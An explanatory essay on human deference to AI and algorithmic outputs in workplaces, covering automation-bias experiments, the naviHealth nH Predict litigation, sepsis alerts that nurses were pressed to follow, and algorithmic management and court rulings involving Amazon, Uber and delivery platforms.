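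Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people can reduce automation bias (accepting bad advice from a machine) and algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice from one) at the same time. In the control group, people who consulted the chatbot followed 88% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between them. With payment and feedback, people followed 92% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. A general warning to be sceptical might have lowered both figures.

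Several conditions affect which mistake people make:

- **Task.** Yasseri and colleagues report that people accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for medical, legal or moral decisions. The Russian experiment suggests that a short justification can weaken this resistance.
- **Expertise.** Knowing the subject helps, as the mammogram results show, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half the misleading cases wrong.
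- **Time pressure.** Older studies linked it to over-reliance. Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle and found that they followed wrong advice about as often as people with unlimited time (72% compared with 75%), though they solved fewer puzzles overall.
- **Visible errors.** Seeing an algorithm fail can put people off it altogether, but feedback on every answer helped Shaw and Nave's participants to be more selective.

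At work, people often don't get feedback like this. A supervisor who cuts a visit to twenty-five minutes may never learn that the worker left before the client had eaten.

People's existing beliefs also affect whether they accept advice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers call this selective adherence.

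The evidence that people use advice to confirm their prejudices comes from the second experiment. The researchers did not find this pattern in a third experiment, which used civil servants. That experiment followed a scandal in the Netherlands in which the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

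The other experiments, by Shaw and Nave and by Marcoccia and colleagues, did not include a human adviser who was equally confident and equally wrong, so some of what they measured may be a willingness to take advice from anyone who sounds sure. If so, "the system says so" persuades people partly because of habits they already had, and a supervisor who thinks a worker is slow may welcome a short time estimate from any source.

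### How a third party judges the dispute

The care worker's dispute goes to a branch manager, and others go to a head teacher or an appeal panel. Yasseri and colleagues point out that much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from studies that pair one person with one machine. Few experiments test how a boss or a panel weighs a claim backed by AI, and the nearest evidence is about blame.

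Legal scholars have worried that officials will follow algorithms to protect themselves. A judge who releases a defendant on an algorithm's advice can point to the score if something goes wrong, while one who overrides the score has to explain why. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In their first experiment, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others the judge received advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either followed or rejected it.

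Respondents blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about nine points more, on a 100-point scale, than one who decided alone, and they blamed a judge who rejected it about six points more. Advice from the probation officer had much the same effect. These differences were small, and a second experiment found no significant effect on average. There was some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought he had handed over his own judgement by agreeing with the algorithm. People with more trust in experts tended to blame him more for disagreeing with it.

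Officials may still defer to an algorithm because they expect it to protect them from blame, even though the public might not react as they fear. Ozer and colleagues cite research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame if they followed the recommendation, though they may also have found it informative. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI warning that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability.

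Assigning blame after a fatal accident is also quite different from settling a dispute over a rota. Ozer and colleagues' respondents already knew that the decision had turned out badly, and nobody asked them whose account of the facts they believed. A branch manager has to decide while the facts are uncertain, and she may have chosen the software herself. Even on blame, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues write in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* that researchers lack crucial knowledge about how citizens assign responsibility when an algorithm is involved in discrimination.

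The experiments on individuals probably apply to third parties to some extent, because a manager, like the participants, reads the output on a screen. She can make an error of commission by upholding a wrong estimate, and she may be more likely to do so if she sees the estimate before she hears the worker. But unlike most participants, she has a person in front of her who disagrees and can say why. It is an open question whether that is enough to cancel the effect.

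### Persuaded, or just keeping quiet

The Russian experiment separated real agreement from compliance by asking participants to say each answer aloud and also write it on a private form. Among those who heard the six actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. With the AI voice, the figure was 2.6% when it gave reasons and 0.8% when it did not. People often went along with the group in public while privately disagreeing, but had little reason to pretend to agree with a machine. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

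A care worker faces both kinds of influence at once. The software's estimate may persuade her, especially if it comes with a plausible explanation, and her supervisor can make it unpleasant to disagree. In Venerina and colleagues' experiment, no human cited the AI's answer, so the results cannot show what happens when the two combine. The strangers on the video call also had far less power over the participants than a supervisor who assigns shifts has over a worker.

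There are also few direct tests of whether subordinates object less when a manager attributes a decision to AI, and either result is plausible. Objecting may feel easier because a complaint about software need not insult anyone, but it may also feel pointless if the manager says she cannot change the decision.

A worker persuaded by the software needs to know how often it is wrong and what it leaves out, while one who stays silent may already know this and need a safe way to say it. Experiments on automation bias explain persuasion much better than silence, which depends on what the organisation does to people who disagree.

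## Rules that turn AI advice into an order

An organisation can call its software advisory and still penalise people who depart from its advice. Staff then have a reason to follow an AI output even when they are sure it is wrong, which is a different problem from automation bias. The best-documented example comes from American health insurance, although the company involved disputes much of it.

### From forecast to target

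naviHealth manages the care that older and disabled Americans receive after they leave hospital. Its customers are insurers that sell Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance. One of those insurers, UnitedHealthcare, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of six million earlier ones and forecasts, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a nursing home.

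In a 2023 investigative series on the company, reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe a two-stage process. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, runs the forecast, collects the patient's records and decides whether to support a longer stay. A physician, called a medical reviewer, then makes any decision to refuse payment.

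Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the forecast helped them understand what a patient was likely to need, but they objected to how managers used it after the purchase. Coordinators who repeatedly asked for longer stays had to explain why, and managers asked whether they needed retraining. In 2021, coordinators in at least two states complained that reviewers were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care.

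In 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a target of keeping their patients' stays within 3% of the forecast. In 2023 it reduced the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if ten patients' forecasts totalled 100 days, their stays had to total less than 101. Former employees said they could be disciplined and possibly fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

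A margin of 1% is very tight for something as variable as recovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasts average ten days and are right on average, but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of six days. The total for ten patients would then typically be about 19 days above or below the forecast (6 × √10). Over 500 patients these differences would partly cancel out, but a coordinator would still have about a 35% chance of exceeding the margin through bad luck alone. The 2023 target also counted short stays, including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so when one patient relapsed, the coordinator could let another stay longer and still meet the target.

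The target could affect a medical reviewer's decision even if the reviewer never looked at the forecast. Coordinators timed their reviews to fit the predicted discharge date, and some hesitated to ask for extensions, so the reviewer's information came from people under pressure to keep stays short. Reviewers also rejected many of the extensions that coordinators requested. In one internal exchange, a supervisor said a reviewer who often rejected them "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth told Ross and Herman that it was unaware of that complaint and that it trains reviewers to read the whole file.

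A training document from about the time of the purchase gave coordinators a response to use when a nursing home thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to say that the forecast came from similar patients across the country, and the document included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the aim was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair to ask a clinician who knows the patient, as long as the coordinator is free to accept the answer.

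### What the company says

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies that nH Predict decides coverage. The company says coordinators can approve care, but only physicians can refuse it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the forecast. Coordinators, it says, use nH Predict to plan for the patient's return home and to help set review dates, but the final schedule depends on their clinical judgement. The company also told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several performance measures and that it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care.

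Both accounts could be largely true. A physician can sign every refusal while a target discourages coordinators from approving longer stays. Federal officials say insurers cannot end this kind of care based on a predicted length of stay alone, but a physician's signature may formally satisfy that rule even when the forecast has shaped all the information the physician sees.

One case is harder to reconcile with the company's account. In 2019 naviHealth was managing the care of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, for a different insurer. nH Predict forecast a stay of 16.6 days, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although Walter could not dress or use the toilet without help. Records that Ross and Herman obtained show that a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast when asserting that she no longer qualified. A federal judge later called the insurer's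 decision "at best, speculative". UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth at the time, and a single case cannot show how often reviewers reasoned this way.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023 in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Social media posts often say that the case concerns an AI system with a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), by the insurance critic Wendell Potter, traces that figure to the complaint. People probably appeal the refusals that look most mistaken, so the appeal results are weak evidence about the other refusals, and a refusal can be wrong even when the AI system's forecast was right.

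In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, both of which depend on whether the insurer kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care.

The two sides then disputed which documents the company had to hand over. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the families part of what they wanted (*Order*, 2026).

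| Subject | What the company must provide | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Software | How nH Predict works, who developed it, and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care, from November 2017 | Discipline records for all other naviHealth employees |
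| Money | Documents about buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and the savings it expected | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Its AI review board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
| Place of care | Policies and training for nursing homes, from January 2017 | The same for two kinds of specialist hospital where it does not use nH Predict |

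The company must also name the staff involved in refusing care to 300 patients. Elkins said that whether it had used nH Predict to refuse care was a question for later in the case. She cited a 2024 Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the insurer brought in the new managers and software together, so the increase alone cannot show how much the forecast contributed.

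The staff records are probably the most useful evidence on whether the forecast was binding, because they could show what happened to a coordinator who disagreed with it. The source code might help an expert judge the forecast's accuracy, but not whether coordinators had to follow it.

Later rulings have dealt only with procedure. In May 2026 Elkins gave the families until 31 December to seek class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). In August UnitedHealth Group called the central allegation false in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) and asked to add a defence that bars challenges to prices approved by a regulator. It noted that neither side had yet questioned any fact witnesses under oath. Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court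 for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

### Two nurses and a sepsis alert

Hospitals can make an alert binding by attaching a protocol to it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused.

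A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" staff judgement.

Hart could have accepted that the woman had sepsis and still been right to refuse to give her fluids, because the catheter was strong evidence against that treatment. The software had only raised a warning. The people who wrote the protocol had made fluids the response to that warning, and the charge nurse used her position to instruct Hart to give them. Hart was also lucky that someone who could change the treatment was within earshot.

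Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, followed a sepsis alert that she believed was wrong, Lisa Bannon reported in *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (*Wall Street Journal*, 2023). The alert flagged a patient with leukaemia, which can alter white blood cell counts much as an infection does. Beebe could override it with a doctor's approval, but she said she faced discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although she thought the test was unnecessary and knew it carried a small risk of infection. By her account, the patient did not have sepsis.

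A blood test burdens a patient much less than a large volume of fluid, so a hospital can reasonably require one on weaker evidence. A hospital can also require even less, such as a bedside check. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but that bedside staff must evaluate every one. Kaiser says that its tools support clinicians and that care teams make the decisions. This requirement to check alerts takes nurses away from other patients, as Mitchell complains, but it still lets them conclude that nothing is wrong.

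Surveys by the union National Nurses United suggest that other nurses have had similar experiences. In 2023, the union asked 1,042 registered nurses whether a clinical algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. About a quarter said yes. Of those, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The question covered staffing as well as treatment, and the override figures come from only about 250 people.

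In 2024 the union surveyed more than 2,300 nurses. Half said their employers used algorithms to work out how much care patients needed, and 69% of those nurses said the results did not match their own assessments, though a mismatch does not show who was right. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, and nurses with a complaint had more reason to answer, so neither survey gives a reliable national rate.

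### How accurate the sepsis alerts are

The best-known sepsis software comes from Epic, which supplies electronic health records to hundreds of American hospitals. Researchers often grade such software by the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing would earn a grade of 0.5, and perfect ranking would earn 1. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that Epic's first model earned grades from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests.

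Part of that range probably reflects when researchers measured the predictions. A model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating, which does little to help them. 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a study of 77,582 patients by Kamran and colleagues. When they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model scored 0.62.

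Timing was also a problem in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. Within a six-hour window around the onset of sepsis, the first model caught 14.7% of cases, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that each hospital trains this version on its own patients, whereas the first used one fixed formula everywhere. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. This was a clear improvement, but performance varied considerably between institutions, and the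 model still produced many alerts, few of them correct. Epic told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with its sepsis model.

Other sepsis systems seem to have helped patients. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022, *Nature Medicine*) studied an alert called TREWS at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Clinicians may have confirmed the clearer cases sooner, which could explain part of the difference. Boussina and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different system. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, though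 other changes in care could have contributed.

### What a penalty does to the decision

Better software would make mistaken alerts less common, but a nurse who thinks she has found one must still decide what to do. Suppose she is 70% sure an alert is wrong, following a wrong alert does the patient 4 points of harm, and overriding a right one does 6 (all invented numbers). She can find the expected harm of each choice by multiplying the harm it would do if mistaken by the chance that it is mistaken.

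| What the nurse takes into account | Follow the alert | Override it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the patient only | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |
| Also a penalty of 5 for a mistaken override | 2.8 | 0.3 × (6 + 5) = 3.3 |
| Also a penalty of 5 for every override | 2.8 | 1.8 + 5 = 6.8 |
| Also a penalty of 5 for a mistake of either kind | 0.7 × (4 + 5) = 6.3 | 3.3 |

If she considers only the patient, she should override the alert, because the expected harm is 1.8 if she overrides it and 2.8 if she follows it. A penalty for mistaken overrides raises the expected loss from overriding to 3.3, so following the alert becomes the safer choice for her, even though the patient's expected harm is still one point higher that way.

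The penalty also raises how sure she needs to be that an alert is wrong before she should override it, from 60% to 73%. All this assumes that she minds a point of punishment as much as a point of harm to the patient. A braver nurse would still override the alert under a larger penalty, and one who couldn't afford to lose her job might follow it under a smaller one.

A penalty for every override has a much stronger effect. Even if the nurse is certain that the alert is wrong, she loses 4 by following it and 5 by overriding it. The former naviHealth coordinators described a similar penalty, since every extra day counted towards their margin whether or not the patient needed it. Informal obstacles can have the same effect as formal discipline. If a nurse has to track down a busy doctor before each override, the extra work penalizes correct overrides too.

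Penalising nurses for following a wrong alert, as well as for wrongly overriding a correct one, gives them a reason again to choose what is better for the patient. But organisations may find an unauthorised override much easier to spot than needless treatment that followed the protocol, so they can still end up punishing mostly overrides.

### The case for protocols

Administrators can reply that the nurse's 70% is only her opinion. If nurses who feel 70% sure are right only half the time, the expected harm is 0.5 × 4 = 2 from following the alert and 0.5 × 6 = 3 from overriding it. A rule that discourages overrides would then help patients, even if it seemed unfair to the nurse.

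Speed also matters in sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A protocol lets staff start treatment without first settling an argument, and it protects patients whose nurse is inexperienced or too busy to notice the early signs.

Some evidence suggests that mandatory protocols save lives. New York has required hospitals to follow sepsis protocols since 2013. Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis*, found that deaths fell more there than in comparison states without such a rule. This finding supports organised treatment of sepsis, but the rule did not tell staff to obey an AI alert, so the finding cannot justify giving fluids to every patient whom software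 flags.

naviHealth's managers also had a real problem to solve. Nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients for as long as possible, sometimes after they had stopped needing care. Most people would rather recover at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. One former coordinator told Ross and Herman that she supported using the algorithm for this reason, even though she thought every part of the company wanted to make money. A forecast gives an insurer a way to question unusually long stays. It can do that without a target that counts every extra day against the coordinator.

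### Telling a good protocol from a suppressed objection

To judge the rule, the hospital needs to find out how often staff who disagree with an alert are right, including those who follow it anyway. A high compliance rate does not show this, because staff may comply either because the protocol is good or because they are afraid to object. The hospital could let nurses record "I disagree" before the outcome is known, whether or not they comply, and have someone check those cases later. In the example above, the rule would be harming patients if the objections were right more than 60% of the time.

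Counting only overrides would mislead the hospital. If it punishes mistakes, nurses will mostly override alerts when they are nearly certain. The overrides will then look very accurate, while many weaker but still sound objections go uncounted. The reviewers also need to judge the action the nurse objected to. A later diagnosis of sepsis would not have proved Hart wrong, because his patient could have had sepsis and still been unable to tolerate the fluids.

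Discipline records provide a second test. An independent clinician could sort past overrides into justified and unjustified ones. If the hospital disciplined staff about equally often for both, it was punishing disagreement instead of bad judgement.

Another way to judge a rule is to see what happens when managers change it but keep the same staff. In November 2023 naviHealth lifted a separate set of restrictions on which requests for nursing-home care its frontline clinicians could approve. One employee told Ross and Herman they were surprised by the abrupt move from very tight limits to letting staff approve requests. The company said an internal review had found that these clinicians could handle more cases themselves. If approvals then rose and fewer patients ended up back in hospital, the restrictions had probably been blocking good judgement, but if patients did no better, the restrictions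 may have been preventing waste. The comparison would have to start with refusal rates, which naviHealth told the reporters it did not know.

Independent physicians could review a random sample of past refusals without seeing the forecast. This would avoid the main weakness of the 90% figure in the Lokken complaint, which is that it covers only the few patients who appealed. The reviewers would also need to know what the coordinator had originally wanted to do, but a coordinator who expected trouble may never have written that down.

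## Automated ratings and decisions about workers

naviHealth measured its coordinators against a forecast about patients. Many employers also use software to score the workers themselves, and a low score can cost someone pay, shifts or a job. This is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, reward or discipline workers. Wood (2024), in *Algorithmic Management*, traces the idea to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft, which ran large workforces without employing them in the traditional sense.

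Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, sorted what these systems do into three functions:

- **Directing.** The software recommends an action or restricts the worker's options. A delivery app may suggest a route, for example, or offer a courier orders from only one part of town.
- **Evaluating.** It records what workers do and rates them on it.
- **Disciplining.** It rewards workers who score well and replaces those who don't. On a platform such as Uber, replacing someone usually means deactivating (closing) their account.

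A home-care agency's software directs a care worker when it allots twenty-five minutes to a visit. If the agency also records how long she stays, it can evaluate her against the same figure.

### From a recorded visit to a dismissal

Suppose the agency scores care workers on the share of visits they finish within the allotted time, and expects at least 90%. In one month the care worker makes 120 visits. Twenty are to the client who needs a hoist, and each takes forty minutes, which is longer than the software allots. She finishes 95 of the other 100 on time, so her score is 95/120, or 79%. If the software had allotted forty minutes for each visit to that client, her score would have been 115/120, or 96%.

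| Step | What happens | What the worker can see | Who could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Her phone logs when she arrives and leaves | Her own times, but nowhere to enter a reason | Head office, by adding a place for reasons |
| Score | The software calculates 79% | The percentage, but not which visits lowered it | Head office, by leaving out visits with a disputed time |
| Threshold | The software compares 79% with 90% | The target, but not why the agency chose it | Head office |
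| Warning | The software drafts a letter and her supervisor delivers it | The letter | The supervisor, if the agency lets him withdraw it |
| Dismissal | A third warning sends the case to the branch manager | Her record of warnings | The branch manager, if she looks behind the warnings |

The 79% figure is accurate, because the worker did overrun on 25 visits, but the time allotted to one client was wrong. That mistake becomes harder to see at each step. At the start, the worker could have argued with her supervisor about a hoist. By the end, the branch manager sees three warnings and may treat them as separate pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same wrong estimate.

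Delivery platforms use similar steps. In interviews for *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), a manager at one such company described a "laddering" of penalties. The platform first notifies a courier of a problem, then issues a warning, then temporarily blocks the account, and finally closes it. A manager elsewhere described a quicker method, in which the system blocked people for a couple of hours as soon as it detected an unusual transaction. He said that gaming and fraud fell sharply. But a worker flagged by mistake would have lost those hours before anyone heard an explanation.

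### Who defines good work, and who can change the result

The employer has power over the worker because it holds the data and decides what counts as good work. The care agency chose to count minutes. If it had counted falls, missed meals or complaints instead, the same worker might have ranked among its best. She can dispute the 79% only by the measure the agency chose, using the agency's records.

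The manager who delivers the decision gains a different kind of power by saying they can't change it. This may be true, or the manager may want to avoid an argument, but either way the worker has nobody to persuade. A supervisor who says "the system has issued a warning" instead of "I think you're too slow" can sympathise with the worker while handing her the letter, and doesn't have to defend an opinion.

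In *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for ‘productivity’* (2019), Colin Lecher of The Verge described an automated system at an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, drawing on a letter that Amazon's lawyer had written in a labour dispute. The system tracked each worker's rate of work and the time they spent away from scanning packages. According to the letter, it generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers there for low productivity in little more than a year. The company told Lecher that supervisors could override the process.

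Both of Amazon's statements could be true. A dismissal may go ahead unless a supervisor steps in to stop it. To decide whether to step in, the supervisor needs to know why a worker stopped scanning, because the gap alone does not show whether she was resting or dealing with a jammed conveyor. Studies of Amazon that Wood cites suggest that managers mostly react to the software, encouraging or disciplining workers when it prompts them. One study concluded that Amazon's management "consists of executing decisions based on data analytics".

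A process without supervisors can also protect the employer. If a dismissed worker claims that a manager singled her out, the company can reply that the software applied the same target to everyone. That is evidence against a personal grudge, but it does not show that the target was reasonable or that the software measured her work correctly.

### What Uber called human review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide whether people at Uber had really reviewed what its software flagged. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, gives Uber's description of the process. Software used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and two members of a risk team then made the decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts before confirming fraud. The team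 was based in Kraków, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case.

A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, by another law firm, De Clercq, explains that the two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, and that the judges considered this meaningful human involvement.

In April 2023 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. It found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed that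 driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this.

The court therefore gave more weight to a conversation than to the agreement of two employees, which seems right. Two people who read the same fraud signal and follow the same protocol may well make the same mistake, while a driver can tell an interviewer something the software never recorded. But an interviewer can also hear the driver out and still confirm whatever the software flagged. Better evidence would be the share of flagged drivers whom the team cleared, and how often it cleared them after hearing from them.

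The court ruled the same day in two linked cases, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* lists the decisions that the court classed as automated in the three rulings. Besides deactivating drivers for suspected fraud, these included assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and a "fraud probability score".

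Drivers were entitled to an explanation of these decisions. Metikoš (2023) reports in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the companies had to disclose which factors they used and roughly how much each one counted, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade their fraud checks. The worry about fraud is reasonable, since the managers whom Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed described couriers who exploited every loophole they found. The court replied that the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information, and that refusing to disclose anything was disproportionate.

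Metikoš welcomes these rulings but criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. The driver whom Uber had interviewed also lost the claim for an explanation. A company can therefore owe a worker less information when a person took part in the decision, even if that person contributed less than the software.

In October 2023 the lower court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the explanation they had won in court. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the drivers' union, reports that Uber had supplied more information about its human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the automated part. The penalties were growing by €4,000 a day. The judge wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately because it did not want to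 reveal how its business worked.

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €825 million for decisions made between 2018 and 2022 that it found no human had reviewed. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data regulator, says Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. They also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some of them permanently. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped doing this.

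Uber is appealing the Dutch regulator's fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions. Drivers earn nothing through the app while suspended, and they still lose those fares if a later review restores their accounts.

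### Working around the software

Workers who cannot get a decision changed sometimes alter what the software records. Researchers call this and other resistance to algorithmic management "algoactivism". Dasgupta and colleagues studied it from the companies' side, through 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described couriers who rejected orders until the fee rose, faked their location, worked from duplicate accounts or marked food as delivered when it never arrived.

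The platforms responded with new controls. One capped the fee for an order, at £45 in one manager's example, so that couriers could not push it up indefinitely. It also began checking couriers' faces at intervals and requiring a two-digit code from the customer at the door. A manager said the code had cut false deliveries from about 2% of orders to about 0.2%. The cap also limited the pay of couriers who had done nothing wrong, and the code added time to each of their deliveries. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who exploit a gap may unwittingly help the platform find and close it.

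The interviews make this plausible but cannot show how often it happens. They record what managers remembered and were willing to say, and the researchers did not interview couriers or check the managers' accounts against company data. Only nine of the 73 people who accepted the researchers' LinkedIn invitation agreed to an interview, and the rest of the sample came through personal contacts and referrals. Some platforms might also have added the same controls anyway.

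The study's idea of resistance is also very broad. It includes both turning down a low fee, which is bargaining, and keeping a customer's dinner, which is theft. A door code is a reasonable response to theft. Managers also argued that couriers who fake their location take work from those who don't.

Open protest had different results. One manager said that when riders collectively withdraw their labour, "the algorithm can't fix that", and some companies talked to couriers' representatives. Platforms had also learned to limit the damage, for example by automatically hiding restaurants when too few couriers were working. One manager said a strike just before Valentine's Day had cost the company only about "13k", and thought the main risk was to its reputation.

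Another 2026 study, *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, examines the conflict from the drivers' side. Martin Adam and colleagues used software to find recurring topics in several sources of data about Uber drivers, then interpreted the material by hand. They found that drivers have different means of contesting algorithmic management. Some understand how the algorithm behaves, some can switch to another platform, and some have the documents or contacts to make themselves heard.

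Some drivers used these resources to do better within the system, by choosing trips carefully or exploiting loopholes. Others used them to become less dependent on Uber or to challenge it openly. In an interview in the University of Göttingen's *New Publication on “How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management”*, Adam calls the use of loopholes a "cat-and-mouse game", much as the delivery managers did. He says open challenges can have more lasting effects, especially when they change rules or institutions. He also warns that a platform cannot take drivers' silence for agreement, because drivers who don't resist may lack the means to.

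The study develops a theory of how drivers resist, but does not measure how often each approach succeeds. It covers a single company, which the researchers call an extreme case. A drivers' organisation in San Francisco supported the project, so the findings may reflect organised drivers better than isolated ones. But the Dutch fine fits Adam's view of open challenges. The fine came six years after a 2020 complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers.

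### When workers prefer the algorithm

Some workers think software treats them more fairly than a supervisor would. The best evidence comes from another warehouse, run by the Chinese company Alibaba. In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) report a 15-day experiment there with workers who collected products for orders. Half received their lists from a machine that supposedly used an algorithm, and half from a person, but both groups' lists followed the same rule. The workers who used the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and worked 16% to 18% more efficiently.

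The machine was no fairer than the person, because both applied the same rule. Workers may have suspected the person of giving easy lists to friends, and in many workplaces that suspicion would be reasonable. The result also shows that people may accept a bad rule more readily when a machine applies it.

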